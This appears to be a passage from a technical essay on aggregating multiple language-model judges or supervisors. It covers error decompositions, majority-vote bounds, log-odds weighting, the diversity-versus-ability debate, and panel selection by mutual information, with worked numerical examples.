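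Wood and colleagues call the difference between the average bias and the panel's bias the disparity. For squared error, it is the spread of the members' systematic errors around their mean. Diversity includes both the disparity and the reduction in variance. If all members have the same systematic error, the disparity is zero and averaging doesn't reduce bias. If their systematic errors differ, the panel's bias is lower than the average bias, but it may still exceed the best member's. For example, three supervisors with systematic errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 have an average bias of 0.0167 and a panel bias of 0.01, but the third supervisor's bias is 0.

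Language models differ systematically as judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judge models' scores was two to four times that across ten runs of a single judge. On faithfulness, for example, Mistral-Large-3 gave a mean score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. Rerunning one judge would average out only the smaller variation between runs. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in judges' general leniency accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores when one judge scored one response to each task.

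Such differences can help when models are combined. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three judges that used different models, and could also use different prompts and rating scales, had on average 37.0% less bias than single judges when rating sentiment and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. Using more than three judges brought little further benefit.

Differences between judges reveal only the systematic errors they do not share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of a shared error. Language models' ratings of a response's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If the human ratings are the standard, a panel of such judges will overrate the verbosity of long responses however many members it has.

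Evaluators' systematic errors may also be correlated without being identical. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates a part common to all evaluators, which averaging does not reduce, from a part that varies between them. If the varying parts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging twelve evaluators reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones, while random noise falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. A developer who reruns such a panel will therefore get much the same score each time, but this consistency is not evidence that the score is right.

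### One training corpus or many imagined ones

Whether a mistake counts as bias or as covariance depends on what the expectation averages over. Krogh and Vedelsby average over the members of one existing ensemble. Brown and colleagues average over possible training sets, which the members may or may not share. Wood and colleagues allow averaging over any randomness in how the models are produced, including a random draw from a fixed pool of finished models. For supervisors trained on the same corpus, this choice changes what every term in the formula means.

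Write a supervisor's score as

sᵢ = t + b + c + uᵢ.

Here b is an error that would appear with any corpus of this kind, c is an error due to chance features of the particular corpus that all the supervisors share, and uᵢ is an error specific to supervisor i. If the corpus were redrawn many times, c would average zero. The uᵢ also average zero and are independent of one another and of c. To match the running example, let b = 0.1, let c have a variance of 0.024, and let each uᵢ have a variance of 0.016. Each supervisor's error then has a variance of 0.04, and the correlation between any two supervisors' errors is 0.024/0.04 = 0.6.

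If the corpus is redrawn each time, c varies, so it contributes to each supervisor's variance and to the covariance between them. If the corpus stays fixed, c is a constant. It joins b in the bias, which becomes (b + c)², and the covariance is zero. To compare the two for nine supervisors, suppose c is +0.155 in half of the imagined corpora and −0.155 in the other half, which gives the required variance:

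| Nine supervisors | Bias | Variance of the average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corpus fixed, c = +0.155** | 0.0650 | 0.0018 | 0.0668 |
| **Corpus fixed, c = −0.155** | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 |
| **Corpus redrawn** | 0.0100 | 0.0258 | 0.0358 |

The average of the two fixed cases is 0.0358, the same as in the redrawn case. The rows differ because they answer different questions: how a panel trained on one particular corpus performs, and how panels perform on average over corpora. The error of a given panel on a given answer involves neither expectation. If its mean score is s̄, the squared error is

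(s̄ − t)² = (b + c + ū)²,

where ū is the mean of the uᵢ. Assigning c to the bias or to the covariance moves it from one column to another without changing the sum. The effect of adding similar supervisors is also the same in both accounts, since only the 0.016/m due to their separate errors can shrink.

Holding the corpus fixed makes the errors independent without removing what they share, as in Dietrich's argument about common causes. A low measured covariance is therefore reassuring only if one knows what the measurement held fixed. Wood and colleagues repeatedly trained models on random samples of 90% of the same data. Any two samples overlapped heavily, so a flaw in the whole data set would have appeared mainly as bias.

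A developer with finished models can't redraw the models' corpus, but can take the expectation over questions by applying the covariance formula to the errors sᵢ − t. Bias is then only the average offset across all questions, so a mistake that the supervisors share on one type of question counts as covariance, just as it counts towards the error correlation of votes.

Adding a supervisor trained on different text can reduce c. The benefit appears as disparity when the corpora are held fixed and as lower covariance when they are redrawn. Suppose two supervisors are each trained on a different corpus, and the corpora's accidental errors are independent. The expected squared error of their averaged score is 0.01 + 0.04/2 = 0.030, lower than the 0.034 that an unlimited number of supervisors from one corpus would reach. But corpora that draw on the same websites and books will share some of these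 errors. The pair keeps its advantage here only if the correlation between the two corpora's errors is below one third.

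## Why disagreement can help or hurt a majority vote

When a panel averages numerical scores, disagreement makes the panel's squared error lower than its members' average squared error, and the size of the reduction doesn't depend on the true score. With a majority vote, disagreement can lower or raise the error rate. Suppose two of three supervisors call a solution correct and the third calls it incorrect. If the solution is correct, one vote is wrong but the majority is right, so voting lowers the error rate from 1/3 to 0. If it is incorrect, two votes are wrong and so is the majority, so voting raises the error rate from 2/3 to 1.

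### An effect that depends on the true label

The decomposition into bias, variance and diversity fails for right-or-wrong verdicts because random variation in a supervisor's votes can remove errors as well as cause them. Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time on a question. If it always gave its most common label, it would always be right, so the variation raises its error rate from 0% to 40%. If it is right only 40% of the time, its most common label is wrong, and the same amount of variation lowers its error rate from 100% to 60%.

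Wood and colleagues therefore measure each quantity by its effect on the error rate. The bias-effect is the error rate of a supervisor's most common answer, beyond any unavoidable noise. The variance-effect is the change in error from using the supervisor's actual votes instead of that answer. The diversity-effect is the average member's error rate minus the majority's. Together they give

expected error = noise + average bias-effect + average variance-effect − diversity-effect.

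This always holds, because each effect is a difference between two error rates and the intermediate rates cancel. The equation describes a panel's gain but cannot predict it. For three supervisors that vote independently on a question, with no noise, the terms are:

| Chance that each supervisor is right | Bias-effect | Variance-effect | Diversity-effect | Majority's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
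| **0.6** | 0 | 0.400 | 0.048 | 0.352 |
| **0.4** | 1 | −0.400 | −0.048 | 0.648 |

Any two of these supervisors disagree 48% of the time in both rows, but voting lowers the error by 4.8 points in one row and raises it by 4.8 points in the other.

Other ways of combining verdicts have the same problem as majority rule. Wood and colleagues prove that under any combining rule, the difference between the members' average error rate and the panel's depends on the true label. Suppose there are two labels, and a share *a* of the supervisors vote against the one the rule chooses. The panel's error rate is then lower than the members' average by *a* if the chosen label is right, and higher by *a* if it is wrong. When the supervisors split, *a* is positive whichever label the rule picks, so whether the panel does better or worse than its average member depends on the true label.

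### Good and bad diversity

Adding up these gains and losses over many questions gives an identity that Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva published in 2010. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) gives it for questions with two labels:

majority error = average error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the proportion of all votes that are wrong but outvoted by a correct majority, and bad diversity is the proportion that are correct but outvoted by a wrong majority.

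The identity explains the two panels of three whose members are all 70% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.29, but whose majorities are right on 55% and 85% of questions. Each panel splits two to one on 45% of questions, so a third of 45%, or 15%, of all votes lose. In the 55% panel, all the losing votes are right. In the 85% panel, they are all wrong. The table adds three independent supervisors and very large panels facing mixtures A and B from the discussion of misleading questions:

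| Members 70% accurate | Pairwise disagreement | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **55% panel** | 30% | 0 | 15% | 45% |
| **85% panel** | 30% | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| **Three independent supervisors** | 42% | 14.7% | 6.3% | 21.6% |
| **Mixture A, very large panel** | 24% | 12% | 2% | 20% |
| **Mixture B, very large panel** | 24% | 0 | 20% | 50% |

The independent supervisors disagree more often than the members of the 85% panel, yet their majority vote is less accurate because nearly a third of their diversity is bad.

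In any panel of three with two labels, good and bad diversity add up to half the pairwise disagreement. If the disagreement rate is 30%, voting can therefore raise or lower the error rate by at most 15 percentage points.

### Disagreement measured without labels

A developer can count disagreements on unlabelled answers, but can't tell which disagreements help the majority vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme example. Two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so their majority is always right. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the majority is always wrong. A diversity measure based only on how evenly the votes split is at its maximum in both cases.

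Some developers might instead judge each supervisor by how often it disagrees with the majority. *ALIVE* (2026) proves that this disagreement rate can differ from the supervisor's error rate by at most the majority's own error rate. This bound is of little use unless developers have some idea of how accurate the majority is. In both the 55% panel and the 85% panel, each supervisor disagrees with the majority on 15% of questions but is wrong on 30%. In the 55% panel, a supervisor that disagrees with the majority is always right, so removing frequent dissenters would remove the best judges on those questions.

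As with averaged scores, disagreement sets a lower limit on error. Two probabilities reported for the same event have an average error of at least half the gap between them. *Probability Contracts* (2026) compared this limit with the actual error for language models that reported the probability of the same event in two ways. The limit was 11% to 52% of the average error, depending on the configuration. One configuration had a smaller gap between its two reports than another (0.06 against 0.19) but a larger error (0.29 against 0.19).

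### Diversity measures compared with accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten measures of diversity, including error correlation, disagreement and the double-fault rate, which is how often two members are both wrong. They first generated artificial panels of three, five and nine classifiers, each about 60% or 70% accurate, with roughly the same dependence between every pair. Every measure had a rank correlation above 0.93 in absolute value with the majority's improvement over the best member. The worst panels were made up of classifiers that were similar but not quite identical, and they did worse than panels of identical classifiers.

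The relationship weakened when the dependence could differ from pair to pair. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 possible panels of three classifiers that were each right on exactly 18 of 30 items. For nine of the ten measures, the rank correlation with majority accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.52. In one panel, the average error correlation was −0.06, but the majority was right on only 17 items, one fewer than each member. That panel had more bad diversity (13 items on which exactly one classifier was right) than good diversity (ten items on which exactly two were right).

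On real data, the diversity measures were nearly useless for predicting how well a majority vote would do. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 panels of three classifiers to diagnose breast tumours, giving each classifier different measurements of the same tissue. No measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority's improvement over the best member, although the improvements were small and so hard to predict. In a final experiment with panels of nine, the correlations between diversity and accuracy averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the data and training method.

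The double-fault rate did better in some settings of that experiment, and in one its correlation with majority accuracy reached −0.95. But it falls as members become more accurate, so it partly measures accuracy. Shipp and Kuncheva made the same point in 2002. In their study, only the double-fault rate and a measure of how much difficulty varies across items correlated reasonably well with majority accuracy.

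*A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (2020) disputes the conclusion that common diversity measures have no clear link to accuracy. Both results could be right, because error correlation and the effective number of votes are better guides to a majority's accuracy when average competence is known and the share of correct votes varies smoothly across questions.

### Guarantees that need no independence

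Some limits on a majority's error hold however the supervisors' errors are related. Let W be the share of votes that are wrong on a question. The majority can be wrong only when W is at least one half. If the majority is wrong on a fraction M of questions, those questions alone contribute at least M/2 to the average error, so

M ≤ 2 × average error.

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, add a limit that takes shared errors into account. When W is at least one half, W² is at least one quarter, so M is at most four times the average of W². That average is the joint error rate, the probability that two members drawn at random are both wrong. The two draws are independent and can pick the same member twice, so

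M ≤ 4 × joint error rate.

In both the 55% and 85% panels, each member is wrong on 30% of questions, and any two different members are both wrong on 15%. A third of random draws pick the same member twice, so the joint error rate is 2/3 × 15% + 1/3 × 30% = 20%. For both panels, the two limits on the majority's error are therefore 60% and 80%.

Masegosa and colleagues also discuss the C-bound, which is at least as tight as the joint-error limit when average error is below one half. For equal votes on a two-way question, it is the one-sided Chebyshev bound used earlier to set an upper limit on correlation.

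| Members 70% accurate | Twice average error | Four times joint error | C-bound | Actual majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **55% panel** | 60% | 80% | 73% | 45% |
| **85% panel** | 60% | 80% | 73% | 15% |
| **Nine supervisors, ρ = 0.4** | 60% | 75% | 71% | 9.8% to 50.2% |
| **Nine independent supervisors** | 60% | 45% | 37% | 9.9% |

The average-error limit is uninformative once average error reaches 50%, as is the joint-error limit once the joint error rate reaches 25%. Even below those points, a 60% limit on the panel's error does not guarantee that the panel beats a coin flip. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* that doubling the average error gives the tightest of the three limits whenever average error exceeds the rate at which two random draws from the panel disagree. For a very large panel of supervisors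 with 70% accuracy, that condition holds when the error correlation is above about 0.29.

The factor of two cannot be improved without further information. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes panels whose majority error is almost twice the average error. Suppose 50 of 101 supervisors are always right and the other 51 are all wrong on the same 20% of questions. The average error is 10.1%, but the majority's error is 20%.

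A lower Chebyshev limit also doesn't imply a lower error. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that the limit falls as the correlation between a model's simulated roles falls, but this doesn't justify its conclusion that majority accuracy improves. For example, three copies of a supervisor with 70% accuracy have a correlation of 1, a limit of 84% and an actual error of 30%. The 55% panel has a much lower correlation and a limit of 73%, but its actual error is 45%.

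### A condition under which voting does no harm

Theisen and colleagues rule out panels like the 55% one with a condition on the whole panel that they call competence. For every t between 0 and ½, questions on which the share of wrong votes lies between t and ½ must be at least as common as questions on which it lies between ½ and 1−t. Roughly, narrow right majorities must be at least as common as equally narrow wrong ones. One can then match each question with a wrong majority to a question with a right majority and an outvoted minority at least as large. Good diversity is therefore at least as large as bad diversity, and the majority's error is no higher than the average member's.

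The 85% panel satisfies this condition, but the 55% panel does not. A very large panel facing mixture A also satisfies it, even though mixture A fails Dietrich and Spiekermann's tendency to competence. The condition also halves the joint-error limit. For the 85% panel, that limit falls from 80% to 40%, but the average error of 30% is a tighter limit.

For panels that satisfy the condition, disagreement limits how much voting can help. Theisen and colleagues define the disagreement-error ratio as the disagreement between two random draws divided by the average error. With two labels, the proportion of errors that voting removes is between this ratio minus one and the ratio itself, and is never negative. The 85% panel has a ratio of 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, and voting removes half of its errors. If the ratio is close to zero, voting can remove very few errors, so one supervisor is nearly as good as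 the panel.

Theisen and colleagues found that the condition held for most of the trained ensembles they examined. In six of eight settings, the disagreement-error ratio had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the proportion of errors removed. Kuncheva and Whitaker found a much weaker relationship on real data, but the two studies compared different things. Theisen and colleagues varied the capacity or training of one type of model within each setting, and measured both disagreement and improvement relative to average error.

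Voting helped least when models could fit their training data perfectly. One example was a set of 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that were pretrained from different random starting points and then fine-tuned on the same data. Their disagreement-error ratio was below one on all seven language tasks, and voting removed few errors. The models slightly violated the competence condition on two of the tasks, possibly because the test sets were small. These models were much more alike than supervisors from different developers would be, so the result is weak evidence about how voting would work on a mixed panel.

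A developer needs labelled answers to check the condition, because it depends on which majority votes are right. A developer who applies the disagreement-error ratio to unlabelled answers assumes that the condition still holds for them.

### Tighter limits since 2024

*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) defines a panel's polarization as the majority's error rate divided by the joint error rate. Polarization can be as high as 4, but it is at most 2 for panels that satisfy the competence condition. It is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25 for the 55% panel and 0.75 for the 85% panel. The paper conjectures that polarization stays below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, and this held for all but one of the image classifiers tested.

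If the conjecture applied to supervisors with a joint error rate of 20%, the majority's error would be at most 26.7%. But measuring polarization directly requires the majority's error rate, the quantity of interest, so the measurement is useful only if it carries over from one panel to another. Kim and colleagues found that polarization was nearly constant on a given data set, regardless of the networks' design, and used measurements on three networks to predict the error of larger ensembles. They tested this only on image classification.

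Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, tighten the factor of two by using the smallest share of wrong votes that can make the majority wrong. With three equal votes, that share is two thirds rather than half, so the majority's error is at most 1.5 times the average error. When the average error is 30%, the limit is 45%, which the 55% panel reaches. For nine equal votes the factor is 1.8, and it approaches 2 as the panel grows.

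Unequal weights can lower the factor by preventing close splits. Leblanc and Germain adjust the weights to lower it, which sometimes reduces accuracy. On Adult, a standard data set, their method guaranteed an error of at most 23.2% and had a test error of 21.7%. Choosing the weights by the joint-error limit guaranteed an error of at most 52.9% but had a test error of 15.8%. Giving all the weight to one supervisor lowers the factor to 1, its minimum, but loses the benefit of the others.

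All these limits infer the majority's error from its members' errors. Bastian and colleagues instead bound it using the majority's own mistakes on labelled questions. Their method also covers weights learned from the same labels, with a penalty that depends on how far the learned distribution of weights departs from one chosen in advance. For equal weights fixed beforehand there is no penalty. If the majority's observed error rate on N labelled questions is r̂, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate r satisfies

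r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1−r̂) ln((1−r̂)/(1−r)) ≤ ln(2√N/δ)/N.

Suppose nine independent supervisors, each with 70% accuracy, judge 1,000 labelled questions, and their errors occur at exactly the expected rates. The majority is wrong on 9.9% of the questions, and the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 14%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version of the joint-error limit that also allows for a finite sample, but with the same labels and confidence it guarantees only that the error rate is below about 65%. Both guarantees apply to new questions only if those questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

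## When one more weak supervisor improves the labels

Adding a supervisor improves the labels if it corrects more of them than it makes wrong. For simple panels, one can calculate in advance when this will happen.

### Equal votes

Suppose a supervisor has accuracy *a*, and a developer adds two weaker ones with accuracy p. All three vote independently, with equal weight, on questions with two labels. The newcomers change the result only when both vote against the original supervisor. They correct a wrong label with probability (1−a)p² and spoil a right one with probability a(1−p)², so the panel gains only if

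p²/(p² + (1−p)²) > a.

The left side is the probability that two weak supervisors are right when they agree. At p = 0.7 it is 84.5%, so adding two such supervisors to one with 80% accuracy raises the accuracy of the labels to 82.6%, but adding them to one with 90% accuracy lowers it to 86.8%. Two supervisors with 60% accuracy improve the labels only if the original supervisor's accuracy is below 69.2%. For two with 80% accuracy, the threshold is 94.1%.

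The same line applies to any panel with an odd number of independent supervisors that all have accuracy *a*. Two newcomers can overturn only a one-vote lead, and a one-vote lead is right with probability *a*. One-vote leads are rarer in larger panels, so the effect is smaller. Adding two 70% supervisors raises accuracy by 2.6 points when the panel is a single 80% supervisor, but by only 0.2 points when it is nine of them.

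If a coin flip decides ties, adding one supervisor to an odd-numbered panel of equally accurate supervisors helps only if the newcomer is more accurate than they are. A weaker one slightly lowers the panel's accuracy. In an even-numbered panel, the new vote matters only when the others are tied, so the newcomer helps if it is right on more than half of those questions. For example, two 80% accurate supervisors with a coin flip for ties are right 80% of the time, and adding a 70% accurate supervisor raises this to 86.4%.

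When votes are dependent, two newcomers help if they are right on more than half of the questions where they overturn the panel's label. This is harder when the newcomers share errors. For example, the two 70% supervisors that are both right on 56 of 100 questions and both wrong on 16 are right only 77.8% of the time when they agree (56 of 72). Adding them to an 80% supervisor whose errors are independent of theirs lowers accuracy from 80% to 78.4%. Newcomers can also share errors with the original supervisor, and they cannot correct the errors that all three make.

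### Weighting votes by log-odds

Two 70% supervisors make a 90% supervisor worse only because all three have the same weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, derived the best weights for independent voters when both labels are equally likely beforehand:

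wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)).

This is the log-odds that supervisor i is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof, which in effect extends the odds calculation for a vote's margin to supervisors of unequal accuracy. The odds that a solution is correct are the product of p/(1−p) over the supervisors that call it correct, divided by the same product over those that call it incorrect. The best rule chooses "correct" when these odds exceed one. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the rule chooses the label whose supporters have the greater total weight.

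A 90% supervisor has a weight of 2.20 and a 70% supervisor has 0.85. Two 70% supervisors have a combined weight of only 1.69, so they can never overrule the 90% one, but three have 2.54 and can do so if they are unanimous. The table compares the two rules:

| Accuracy of one 90% supervisor plus | No others | Two at 70% | Four at 70% | Six at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal votes** | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
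| **Log-odds weights** | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 93.2% |

When the weights are known, adding an independent supervisor doesn't make the labels worse, because the voting rule can always leave it out. A supervisor that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so each of its votes counts as a vote for the opposite label.

These weights assume that a supervisor recognises right and wrong solutions equally well. If it accepts 90% of right solutions but rejects only 60% of wrong ones, its acceptances should have a weight of ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, and its rejections a weight of ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79. If approving a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a right one, the developer can require acceptances to outweigh rejections by a set margin.

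Berend and Kontorovich show that the best rule's error rate depends mainly on the sum of (pᵢ−½)wᵢ over the panel. Their upper and lower limits on the error are far apart, but the sum gives a rough idea of how much each added supervisor helps. A supervisor with 90% accuracy adds 0.88 to the sum, one with 70% adds 0.17, and one with 60% adds 0.04. One supervisor at 90% helps about as much as five at 70% or 22 at 60%, provided all are independent.

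Log-odds weights can greatly reduce accuracy when votes are dependent. Suppose a developer adds three copies of one 70% supervisor to the 90% supervisor. The copies always agree, so their combined weight of 2.54 outvotes the 90% supervisor's 2.20 in every disagreement, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. A rule based on the joint probabilities of all the votes would count the copies as one supervisor and follow the 90% supervisor. Weighting also can't add information that the votes lack. Kohli found that accuracy-weighted voting and another standard method closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine judges and simulated independent votes, even when the methods could use the correct labels.

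### How many labels the weights take

In practice, a developer has to estimate each supervisor's accuracy from labelled questions. Berend and Kontorovich prove that all n estimated weights are within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1−δ, if the number m of labelled questions for each supervisor satisfies

m × min(p, 1−p) ≥ 3 ln(4n/δ)/t², where t = (√(4ε+1) − 1)/4.

For nine supervisors, an ε of 0.5 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2,000 questions for a supervisor with 70% accuracy and 5,900 for one with 90%. The better supervisor needs more because its weight depends on its error rate, which takes more questions to estimate when errors are rare.

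Far fewer labels than the formula gives are often enough, because it is a worst-case bound. The standard error of an estimated weight is roughly 1/√(mp(1−p)). With 100 questions, that is 0.22 for the 70% supervisor and 0.33 for the 90% one. The estimated weights would then let two 70% supervisors overrule the 90% one about one time in eight, and when they did, accuracy would be 3.2 points lower. With 1,000 questions, this would happen less than one time in 1,000.

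Very small samples can also make a supervisor's estimated weight infinite. This happens if the supervisor gets every labelled question right, which one with 90% accuracy has a 12% chance of doing on 20 questions. For such cases, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it doesn't take full advantage of one excellent supervisor. A supervisor with a perfect record gets a weight of 0.5, so three supervisors with estimated accuracies of 70%, weighted 0.2 each, can overrule it.

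They also give a Bayesian rule, which is optimal if the developer's prior beliefs about accuracy are right. If the developer starts out believing that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the rule adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each supervisor's record before calculating the log-odds. A supervisor with 20 right answers out of 20 then gets a weight of ln 21, or about 3.0.

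### Adding a score to an average

Suppose m supervisors' average score has an error e on each question, with a mean square of V across questions. A newcomer's error u has a mean square of v. Let c be the mean of the product eu, called the cross-moment. If all m+1 scores count equally, the new average has an error of (me + u)/(m+1), and its mean square is

(m²V + 2mc + v)/(m+1)².

This is lower than V only if

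2mc + v < (2m+1)V.

Consider a panel of four with V = 0.04. One candidate is as accurate as the whole panel but makes nearly the same errors. The other has twice the mean squared error but makes different ones:

| | Near-copy | Weaker but different |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer's mean squared error, v** | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| **Cross-moment with the panel, c** | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| **2mc + v (must be below 0.36)** | 0.328 | 0.160 |
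| **New error with equal weights** | 0.0387 | 0.0320 |
| **New error with the best weight for the newcomer** | 0.0380 | 0.0310 |

The near-copy reduces the panel's error by 3%, and the weaker supervisor reduces it by 20%. A newcomer whose cross-moment is zero can have up to nine times the panel's mean squared error without making the panel worse. But a weaker newcomer helps only if its errors differ enough from the panel's to make up for its larger error. With v = 0.08, the newcomer stops helping once c reaches 0.035, even though its errors are still less closely related to the panel's than the near-copy's are.

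The best weight for the newcomer is (V−c)/(V+v−2c), which is 50% for the near-copy and 30% for the weaker supervisor. This weight is positive whenever c is below V, so a newcomer that would make an equal average worse can still improve a weighted one. But in this example, the best weight improves little on an equal average, and it also has to be estimated.

A developer should not replace c with a correlation, because correlations ignore average offsets. If the panel and the newcomer both score answers 0.1 too high on average, the shared offset adds 0.01 to c but doesn't change their correlation.

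Adding the newcomer improves an equal average if v − V is less than m/(m+1) times the mean squared gap between the newcomer's scores and the panel's, which equals V + v − 2c. This gap can be measured without labels, and it is 0.008 for the near-copy and 0.100 for the weaker supervisor. Estimating v − V requires labelled answers.

### Does diversity trump ability?

The weaker supervisor's advantage over the near-copy resembles a well-known claim about teams. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) reported that a randomly selected team can do better than a team of the best individual performers.

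They supported the claim with a simulation in which solvers search for high points on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. The next team member continues from there, and the team stops when no member can find a higher point. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), with teams of nine and step sizes up to 12. Teams of randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.82 out of 100, compared with 92.53 for teams of top performers, and did better on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. The top performers on a given ring tended to use the same step sizes, so they got stuck at the same points.

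Hong and Page also proved that, for some team size, a random team will outperform an equally large team of the best solvers from a big enough pool. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best point, that at every other point some solver can find an improvement, and that one solver is the best on average.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is false as stated, because it omits the condition that every point must have a different value, and trivial once corrected. Her example has six kinds of solver and unlimited copies of each. A random team of 50 will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the best point. The best 50 out of 10,000 random solvers will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best kind, which do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares a complete set of solvers with a single solver,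 so it doesn't help in choosing among a limited number of distinct candidates.

Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness, not diversity. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

The replies to Thompson mostly concern this last point. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but considered her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the diversity interpretation and called for clearer measures of diversity. Grim and colleagues explain that the measure matters because Hong and Page compared solvers' step sizes position by position, so a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 counted as completely different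 from one with steps 3, 1 and 2. Grim and colleagues instead built teams, without any randomness, to cover as many step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat the random teams. This result answers Thompson's argument about randomness, but not her objection that the theorem relies on copies.

Later work limits the simulation result. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of the random teams had all twelve step sizes between them, so they could search almost exhaustively. On completely random rings, a solver's success on one ring doesn't predict its success on another, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, which gave solvers a skill that carried over between rings. Once the rings were smooth enough, the top performers beat the random teams, though by small margins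 such as 0.760 to 0.756. Random teams moved ahead again when solvers could use a larger range of step sizes. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* goes further and proves a similar theorem, without copies, in which ability trumps diversity.

### From searching to judging

In Hong and Page's model, one solver's discovery is enough to help the team, because all the solvers recognise a higher point when they reach it and the team never moves back down. But when supervisors vote, a majority can overrule the one supervisor that noticed a flaw. If nine independent supervisors each have a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one will find it 96% of the time, but a majority will find it only 10% of the time. Weak but different supervisors are therefore most useful when they report something that a developer can check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

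The evidence on tasks closer to judging is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) describes an earlier study in which the diverse group did better at estimating the number of marbles in a jar, but the same participants' answers to an abstract statistical problem did not confirm the effect. In the paper's own simulations of group decisions, greater individual accuracy went with less diversity in all three studies.

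Two lessons carry over to choosing supervisors, though neither justifies picking them at random. The top scorers on a benchmark may be near-copies of one another, so their individual scores don't measure how well they will work together. A developer should also check that a candidate is accurate on new questions of the kind it will judge.

### Choosing members by joint information

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) chooses a panel by the mutual information between the members' votes and the true label, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from seeing all the votes. If the two labels are equally likely, the uncertainty before seeing the votes is one bit.

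For supervisors that err independently and are each right more than half the time, they prove that the k most accurate ones form the best panel of size k. The best panel can include a less accurate supervisor only if errors are dependent. If errors are equally common for both labels, the information that a newcomer adds is

information in its own vote − overlap between its vote and the panel's votes + information that the panel's errors give about its errors.

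The last term is positive, so correlated errors can make votes more informative. Suppose supervisor A is right on 80% of questions and C on 60%, with both labels equally common. A's vote alone provides 0.278 bits, and adding C's vote has these effects:

| How A and C err | Both wrong | Information in both votes | Accuracy of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independently** | 8% | 0.297 bits | 80% |
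| **C makes all of A's errors and others** | 20% | 0.351 bits | 80% |
| **A and C never err together** | 0% | 0.449 bits | 80% |

If C makes every error that A makes, A is right whenever they disagree. If they never err together, both are right whenever they agree. Either pattern makes C more informative than independent errors would, but the best rule still always follows A, so C helps identify which labels to trust without improving them. A developer who wants better labels rather than better confidence estimates should therefore measure accuracy as well as information.

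Finding the best panel would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so Turkmen and colleagues build the panel one model at a time, choosing whichever adds the most information on labelled questions. They tested this on medical questions from the MedMCQA data set, which they turned into yes-or-no questions about whether a given answer was correct. They used 80% of the questions to choose panels and estimate the best label for each pattern of votes, and tested the result on the rest.

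With five of twelve models, the method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. In one run it chose two OpenAI models with accuracies of 83.1% and 82.2%, then models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google with accuracies between 72.9% and 77.4%. Choosing by accuracy would have put four OpenAI models first. The gain was also small over the best single model, which had an error rate of 16.9% in that run.

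A common selection rule ignores the last term above and so penalises overlap too heavily. It chose an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 66.0% accuracy as the second member and GPT-4.1 nano, with 66.8%, as the third. The ensemble's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%, higher than when members were chosen by accuracy alone.

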